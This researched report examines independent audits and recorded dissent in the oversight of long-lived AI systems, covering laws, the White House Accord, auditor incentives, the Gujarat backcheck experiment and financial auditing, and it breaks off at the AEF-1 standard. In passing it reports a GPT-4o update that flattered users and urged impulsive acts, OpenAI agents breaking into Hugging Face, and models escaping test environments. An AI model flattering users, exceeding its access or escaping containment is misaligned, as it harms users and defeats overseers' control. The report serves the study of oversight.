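# Independent audits and recorded dissent in the long-term oversight of advanced AI systems

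## What audits and recorded dissent are

In an independent audit, an outsider checks a company's claims, systems and practices using stated criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion. Company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains routinely go through such checks. AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

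Recorded dissent, also called a minority view, is a written disagreement with a review's conclusion that gives the dissenter's reasons and stays with the report. A single audit can work without it, though less well. A series of audits over several years needs it more, because each new auditor starts from the last one's conclusions and may not know to test an earlier doubt that nobody wrote down.

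### Evaluations, audits, inspections and investigations

People who write about AI use these words loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) groups most of them under "third-party AI assessment". The differences still matter, because a company that has passed one kind of check has not necessarily passed another.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. For instance, the nonprofit SecureBio tested the biology abilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its public release and had four business days to do it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such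 results about how a model behaves outside the test settings.

An audit ends in a verdict on whether a company meets a standard. It draws on records, interviews and the company's own claims, and may also use evaluations as evidence. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for measuring the company as well as the model, but the narrower sense used here keeps the evidence separate from the verdict. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behavior much, so an audit can take place on schedule and still achieve little if its criteria are poor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues could not point to any set of criteria for frontier AI that was both widely accepted and detailed enough.

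Audits also vary widely in how much confidence they provide. The same paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice in AI, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

In an inspection, a public authority uses legal power to examine a company's work, with or without the company's consent. AI has few examples, and the closest comes from the AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office has had the power to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order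 corrections and impose fines. Late that month it sent its first binding requests for information, some of them about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the answers fall short, the office can go on to evaluate a model itself. Such an evaluation would be a full inspection, but in early November the office was still asking questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies do report incidents to Brussels, but that Brussels had learned of some from the press, and that the companies do not always know what their AI agents are doing.

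An incident investigation starts from an event and works back to its causes. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, decided to send staff to Austin, Texas, because Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen cases. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one of the board's preliminary findings, which would have been hard to get from a test of the software alone. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove on. The board cannot punish anyone for this, but it makes recommendations,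 and Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026) notes that transport companies typically adopt them.

### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for this kind of work, sorts checks by who carries them out. The company itself carries out a first-party check, its customer carries out a second-party check, and somebody else carries out a third-party check.

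Internal teams check a system first and have the best access to it. At frontier developers, these teams typically assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Some companies also keep an internal audit department separate from the product teams and describe it as independent. Brundage and colleagues do not consider such a department independent, because the same company wants to ship the product. They worry about pressure on safety staff to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

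Customers test a model for their own purposes. A hospital that tries a model on its own paperwork learns whether it suits that task, but has little reason to ask what it would do for a hacker. Customers can also use their buying power to push for outside scrutiny. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, suggested in Fortune (2026) that big businesses might demand independent audits of the models they buy.

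A third-party auditor is neither the company nor its customer. Third-party audits vary in depth. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, which use independent methods. A confirmatory assessment presumably costs less, but if the developer overlooked a question, the reviewer may well overlook it too. Outside evaluators can also be embedded in a company, with access much like that of employees. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026.

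### How a sound audit stops being true

A long-lived AI system is one that a company keeps in service for years under one name or role while its models, tools, memory and uses change. The name on the screen stays put. Behind it, any of the following can move:

- The model version. The developer puts a newer model behind the same product.
- Further training. The same model goes through another round, which can alter its manner or its judgement.
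- Tools. A chatbot gains a web browser, or the ability to run code.
- Memory. The system starts to carry notes from one conversation to the next, so that a user of two years' standing meets something different from what a tester meets in a fresh session.
- Permissions. An assistant that could only read email can now send it.
- Users. OpenAI remarked in 2025 that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before.

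The remark comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it within a year, all under the same name. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

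An auditor who examined GPT-4o at the start of that month could have correctly reported that it did not flatter its users excessively. The report would have become false before the month ended, and readers could not have known this from the product's name.

OpenAI did test the new version, and the results looked good in both its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. But none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Running the same checks on the new model therefore did not protect against it, and someone needed to think of adding the missing check.

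Repairing a system also changes it. Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025 to stop its robotaxis from running school bus stop signs, and said in December that it would file a voluntary recall. CBS News reported that Austin had recorded at least four more violations by late January. A year after the update, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, was investigating whether the fix had worked, according to Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

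Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions, such as the model version and safety settings, so that readers can tell when it no longer holds.

### Three kinds of dissent, and whistleblowing

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the April launch that the model felt slightly off. The company weighed this against the good metrics, launched anyway, and later admitted that this was the wrong call. The testers' dissent had pointed to a real problem, but outsiders learned of it only because OpenAI chose to disclose it on 2 May, after withdrawing the model.

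An outside review can involve three kinds of disagreement. One is between members of the same panel. They have usually seen the same evidence, so they differ mostly in judgement, and readers can see from a minority statement in the panel's report where the judgement was close.

Two auditors can also disagree in separate reports. This kind of disagreement is harder to interpret because one auditor may have had better access, used other methods, or looked at an earlier version of the system, and the reader has to work out which before deciding whom to believe. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether auditors with the same evidence come to similar conclusions. They also suggest having a second auditor redo an audit with equivalent access.

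An auditor may also disagree with the company or people who work there. Under the same proposal, the company could correct factual errors in a draft, add evidence and answer the preliminary conclusions, with controls to stop it from steering the result. The final audit record would include the company's objections where appropriate, along with how the auditor dealt with them. Readers will naturally discount what a company says in its own defence, but they can discount it too much, since the company also knows the system best. An engineer who tells the auditor that the official answer is too optimistic has the same inside knowledge, but has a good deal to lose by saying so.

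A record of dissent must show who disagreed, with which claim, and why, so that readers can check it later. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists more than forty authors and notes that, except for the corresponding author, being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. This note is too vague to count as recorded dissent because it gives none of those details.

A whistleblower takes a concern outside the review, to a regulator, a journalist or the public, while a dissenter stays inside it and depends on the review having a place to record the disagreement. Whistleblowing can still help an audit. Brundage and colleagues list protected channels for whistleblowers, and even bounties, among the ways an auditor might discover that a company has withheld something.

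### The review cycle

A full review of a long-lived system goes through nine stages.

1. Obligation: a law, a contract or a public pledge commits the company to a review.
2. Appointment: someone chooses the auditor and settles the fee and the terms.
3. Access: the company opens systems, records and staff to the auditor, within limits.
4. Testing: the auditor runs evaluations, reads the records, interviews people and compares what turns up with the criteria.
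5. Draft: the auditor writes provisional conclusions, and the company can correct errors of fact.
6. Dissent: anyone in the review who still disagrees writes down the disagreement and the reasons for it.
7. Publication: the report comes out, often in a version without confidential details.
8. Response: the company fixes what the auditor found, or explains why it will not.
9. Repeat: a set date, an incident or a material change, meaning one large enough that the earlier audit may no longer hold, starts the next round. The new reviewer begins with the old findings and the old dissents.

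The middle of this resembles the standard process that Brundage and colleagues describe, which goes from scoping and access through evidence, analysis and verification to monitoring and reporting. Their process has no separate stage for dissent, so disagreement enters mainly through the company's comments on the draft. Adding one before publication lets panel members and staff object too, and lets readers see their objections in the report. Those readers may not see an objection that appears in a newspaper two months later, and by then the company may have acted on the conclusion.

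Weakness early in the cycle carries through to the end. SecureBio had agreed to five business days with Astra but got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment, NPR reports. Careful drafting could not have made up for the tests it had no time to run.

### Why outside audit became a demand in 2026

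Specialists had already discussed independent AI audits, but in 2026 legislatures and the White House took up the idea. In January, Brundage's new nonprofit institute called for independent audits of frontier models. Several incidents followed. OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, an attack described in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their own models had got out of test environments. Whitford's (2026) *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* reports that by August US state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors. Former employees of AI companies were publicly warning of a threat to humanity's existence, and in a Quinnipiac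 University poll more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* presents all this as the background to the voluntary accord that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. Under the accord, the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Audits appealed partly because they suited people with opposite aims. Some lawmakers hoped to require auditors by law, while the accord, in Eastland's account, was a way to avoid new rules.

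## What makes an audit happen: laws, pledges and contracts

Only one American law requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois enacted it in July 2026, and the requirement takes effect in 2028. Until then, American developers will allow outside audits because they promised to or because a customer insisted. Laws, pledges and contracts differ a good deal in what a company risks by not having an audit.

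| Source | Who needs an outside check, and how often | What the public gets | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers; a third party audits them every year from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | The developer's safety framework, and a report with each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
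| California SB 813 | Nobody; the state sets criteria for approving auditors by 2028 | The criteria | An auditor can lose its approval |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must register from 2029 | A register of auditors | Removal from the register |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Much the same as under SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody; a commission studies how to license auditors | Nothing yet | None |
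| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Makers of the riskiest general-purpose models; outside evaluators test them, with exceptions, if the maker signed the Code | Summaries, where necessary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Six companies; an external auditor or evaluator, at no fixed interval | Nothing | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring software; a bias audit within the past year | A summary of the results | Up to $500, then up to $1,500 per violation |

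None of them provides for recorded dissent. AB 1405 comes closest, because it requires auditors to list what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. An auditor with doubts could use that list, but it records the limits of the work, not disagreement with the conclusion.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act does not cover a developer that builds an equally capable model with fewer operations.

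Each covered company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, the company must also retain an independent auditor every year.

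The audit covers compliance with one section of the act, which mostly requires the company to write a framework, follow it and report honestly. The auditor does not have to decide whether the company's models are safe. The company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and if it sets them too high but follows them exactly, the auditor may well have to report that it substantially complied. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the only ones mentioned in the act are improvements to how the company ensures compliance.

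It is also unclear whether the audit covers incident reports. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the developer's obligations under the act in general. But the statute limits the audit to "this Section", and the duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in a different section. A later clause, on when a federal rule can replace the state's, seems to assume that audits examine incident reporting, so perhaps the drafters meant to include it. The first auditors will have to settle the point with their clients or ask the attorney general.

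The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, describe the methods, and include the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. A team member who disagrees with the lead auditor is still named, but the act doesn't provide a place for the objection. However, the act doesn't forbid a minority statement, so an auditor could insist on one in its contract with the developer.

The act sets a date for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the report. The developer has 30 days to publish the report after receiving it, so the first one may not appear until late 2028 or later. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then.

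The state's emergency management agency can fine a large developer $1,000 a day over a missing or false disclosure statement, a yearly filing that identifies the company. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty over the audit, through a civil action. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue that brings a company under the act. Skipping the audit and failing to follow one's own framework are both violations, so an unfavourable audit could give the attorney general evidence for a case. However, the developer has to hand over only the redacted version, which might omit the most important passages.

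### States that stop short of an audit

California was nearly the first to require audits. The late August 2025 draft of SB 53, covered in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025), still had a section on independent third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill a month later without that section. Amendments had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

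The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework, a requirement Illinois later largely copied. With each new model, developers must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing its risks, but they may lawfully report that none did.

Still, SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and a second analysis from the California Legislature lists failure to do so among the violations that carry a penalty. If the framework promises a yearly outside audit, California law requires the developer to have one. The developer can remove that promise as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

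Commentators disagree about how much checking SB 53 involves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups California's law with New York's and parts of EU law as regimes based on disclosure by developers, and treats verification as what Illinois adds. Cooley's reading seems closer to the text of SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use, but the law gives it no auditor to send into a company.

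California legislated on audits again in September 2026, this time regulating the auditors. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". The act expressly leaves developers free not to hire one. Under an earlier draft, described in the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), they would have had a strong reason to hire one, because courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. In the final version, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a case, which gives developers less reason to volunteer. But the presumption had a serious flaw, since certification by a lenient organization would have protected a developer as much as certification by a strict one.

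The companion act creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor gives the report to the company, which has no duty to publish it. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer them to the attorney general. Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed the 2025 version of the bill, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

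California will thus have approved and registered auditors but no law that requires frontier developers to use them, though that may change. According to MLex (2026), other states will probably pass laws like the two acts in 2027.

Virginia is still studying the issue. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing auditors, and Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects a bill in early 2027. The coalition is not neutral, since it advised lawmakers in Illinois and testified for the California bills.

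Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act shares its core template with the California and Illinois laws. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Neither New York nor California requires an audit.

### The European Union

The AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its maker used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The maker must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

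The EU's AI Act does not require an outside auditor, although the EU does require yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Companies can sign the Code of Practice as a way to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model closely resembles one that they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter because there are few such evaluators. Meta declined to sign the Code and has to satisfy the act by other means.

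These evaluators test a model, while the Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own rules. A developer that sells in both places may face both kinds of scrutiny without any outsider combining the results.

European fines are much larger. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, which, ignoring the exchange rate, is a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

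### Federal bills and the White House Accord

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In September 2026 MLex described federal legislation as stalled, even though Newsom and the major AI companies were asking for national rules. The proposals include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and a draft bill by Anthropic, which would require reporting within 72 hours and limit who may halt a model. The limit also matters for audits, because an auditor who finds something alarming can only report it, and someone else needs the authority to act.

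Illinois lets a developer follow a federal rule in place of the state's only if the federal rule requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. A weak federal law would therefore leave the Illinois audit in place, unless Congress overrode state law altogether. That is a real possibility, and Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind.

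For now the federal government relies on the September pledge, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the pledge's four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing. An independent committee of the board hears from both the internal team and the outside reviewer and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find. If the two disagree, the committee would see both reports, but nobody else might.

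The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. They face no penalties and need not publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also broad. A company could pay a firm to test whether its monitoring catches a few planted problems and arguably meet the pledge without anyone examining how it makes decisions.

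On 3 December 2026 the companies and the administration agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said, less firmly, that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. An auditor hired at the deadline would have been at work for a month by then, so the committee may have little outside evidence to review.

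Even so, if the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a full year before Illinois can demand one.

### Contracts

A customer can also require an audit. A bank buying access to a model could make a yearly outside audit a condition of the contract, and could withhold payment or sue if the developer did not deliver one. Banks have some reason to ask for audits. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend against AI-driven attacks. The request concerned attackers, not the banks' suppliers, but a bank that has to answer questions about AI risk will probably put some of them to its suppliers.

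A contract has an advantage over most of the statutes because the customer can write in whatever it wants, including a right to see any minority view. But the report normally stays between the parties, small customers cannot bargain for one, and the duty ends when the contract does.

### What became of New York City's audit law

A law requiring audits does not guarantee that they take place. Under Local Law 144, employers in New York City may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how the tool selects or scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

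Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider could not tell from a missing report whether an employer had decided the law did not apply or had ignored it. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

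The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. People who wanted to complain may have had trouble getting through, since three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools went to the wrong place.

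Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Whether a company needs an audit depends on its revenue and computing power, not on its own view of how much its product matters. The state will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statement. Anyone can compare that list with the published audits and see whose is missing, which Wright and colleagues could not do in New York. Very few companies meet both the revenue and computing tests, so a developer that failed to file would probably be easy to notice too.

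The act does less about audits that are too lenient. The comptroller exposed the city's weak enforcement by reviewing the same companies the city had reviewed, but nobody in Illinois has a duty to repeat an audit.

### Voluntary or mandatory

The best argument for keeping audits voluntary is that nobody yet knows how to do them well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that experts agree on little about the key risks. If a legislature writes today's tests into law, companies may have to keep running them long after they stop being informative. Evaluators can revise their own voluntary standards, such as AEF-1, much faster. Companies can also start voluntary audits at once, and may be more open with an auditor they invited than with one they had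 to accept.

Singer and colleagues recognise the danger of acting too early, but also the danger of leaving society exposed while lawmakers wait. They point out that models have already got into outside databases and expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

The main problem with voluntary audits is that the company can stop them. This matters most for a system that stays in service for years, because the company will be least willing to renew the audits in a year when it has something to hide. Competition also discourages voluntary audits, since a developer that pays for a thorough audit and delays a release because of it may lose customers to a rival that did neither. A legal duty to undergo audits puts the same burden on both companies.

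Local Law 144 shows that a legal duty to audit can fail when companies decide whether it applies to them and the authority seldom checks. But it is weak evidence for relying on pledges instead. Eighteen posted audits is a poor result, but there is little reason to think employers would have posted more without the law.

Illinois tries to address the concern about outdated tests by leaving technical details out of the statute, which instead requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those hardly exist for frontier AI, as Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026. The accord's first audits could help by showing what works before the Illinois duty begins, but only if the companies publish enough for others to learn from. The accord does not commit them to that.

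## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both the Illinois act and the White House accord, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Most other industries work this way too. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

### How money and access bend a conclusion

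Letting developers choose their own auditors can weaken audits even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose a developer invites three firms to bid for a yearly audit. Two are known for being strict and the third for being practical, so the developer picks the third. If other developers choose the same way, the strict firms lose work and audits become more lenient on average, even though no auditor has relaxed its standards.

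An audit firm that won the job with a low bid has to save somewhere, and it may cut back on testing because testing is expensive. The auditor also faces pressure over the wording of the draft report. The evidence might support calling a safeguard either "adequate" or "adequate with reservations". The company's engineers know the system and argue well against the reservations, while nobody in the meeting argues for the public. The auditor also knows that the contract comes up for renewal in the spring. Dropping two words won't feel dishonest, but next year's audit will start from the softer wording. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Bazerman and others, who thought auditors could not psychologically stay impartial once they were deeply involved in a client's interests.

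An AI evaluator that takes no fee still needs the company to give it access. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. NPR describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided. A nonprofit whose reputation depends on testing the newest models has a lot to lose if a company stops giving it access.

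Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

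Finally, evaluators may want to work for the companies they evaluate, which can usually pay them much more than a nonprofit can.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these pressures matter and can be reduced comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required yearly outside audits of plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

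The formal rules were strict. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

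The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly chose about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
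- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors who came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in boiler smoke, but in the backchecks, 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant looks compliant without attracting attention, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

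The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new one, so recruiting better firms cannot explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39 per cent of auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of backchecks.

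About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks the gap to 0.11, but Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

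The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70 per cent of the time when its own inspectors found a reading over ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

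The experiment cannot separate the effects of the changes, because the plants received them all together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised that step. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, because an assigned auditor whose fee is too small will still skimp on the work, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can skimp and keep the extra money. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

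An AI auditor has much the same incentives as the Gujarat auditors had, but the remedy is harder to copy. A second team can rerun an AI evaluation just as it can remeasure the smoke from a boiler, perhaps more exactly, since a developer can preserve an old model version. However, no instrument can measure whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with a second auditor about that, anyone with an unusual worry would lose money by reporting it. Accuracy bonuses would then discourage the minority views that a long series of audits needs. It seems safer to use them, if at all, only for test results and factual claims.

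Random assignment would also be harder in frontier AI because there are so few developers and evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar plants, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more evaluators. A random draw could easily pick an evaluator with a conflict of interest or no relevant skills. A Gujarat auditor could also do the job in about three days a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and this surely applies to AI.

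The regulator's powers may matter most. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity if an accurate reading showed how much they polluted. The White House accord has no penalties, so a more accurate report under it might change much less.

### What financial auditing has learned

Company accounts are closer to AI in complexity, and regulators have struggled with company auditors for longer. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited the energy trader Enron until the company collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, and it risked losing both if it upset its client. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as investigators approached, and the firm soon went out of business.

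Enron's fees were under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered a great deal to the Houston office that did the work. The people who write an audit report can therefore depend on a client even when their firm is large enough not to and has a reputation to lose.

Credit ratings provide similar evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

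After Enron, Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that inspects audit firms and can fine them. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. The board's inspectors review a selection of audits every year. In 46 per cent of those they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, since inspectors choose some audits because they are risky, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Even so, these rates are high for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections, both of which AI auditors lack.

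Congress also considered mandatory rotation, which would force a company to change its audit firm every few years. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, testified in favour, but lawmakers left it out. Rotation gives an auditor a reason to be careful, because a rival will soon see its files, and less reason to please a client it must leave anyway. But a new auditor does not know the business. In 2003 most large accounting firms told the General Accounting Office, which studied the idea for Congress, that a new auditor would be more likely to miss something in the first years. The firms were not neutral, since they stood to lose clients, but the worry is reasonable.

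The United States requires only that the lead audit partner rotate every five years, so a company can keep the same firm. The European Union requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change firms after ten years, with some extensions allowed.

Gujarat already required plants to change auditors every three years when Duflo and colleagues began their study, but auditors were still filing false readings. A firm that had to leave one plant wanted work at the next, so a reputation for leniency still helped it. Rotation alone therefore looks weak. It could also weaken oversight of a long-lived AI system, because the outgoing auditor may be the only outsider who remembers how the system behaved two years and several updates ago. Overlapping appointments would preserve some of that knowledge.

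### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

AI evaluators have meanwhile written independence rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page explains that Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, founded the forum and chairs it. The clauses at the centre of the dispute over independence are these:

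- Section 2.2, on control. The company whose system is under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
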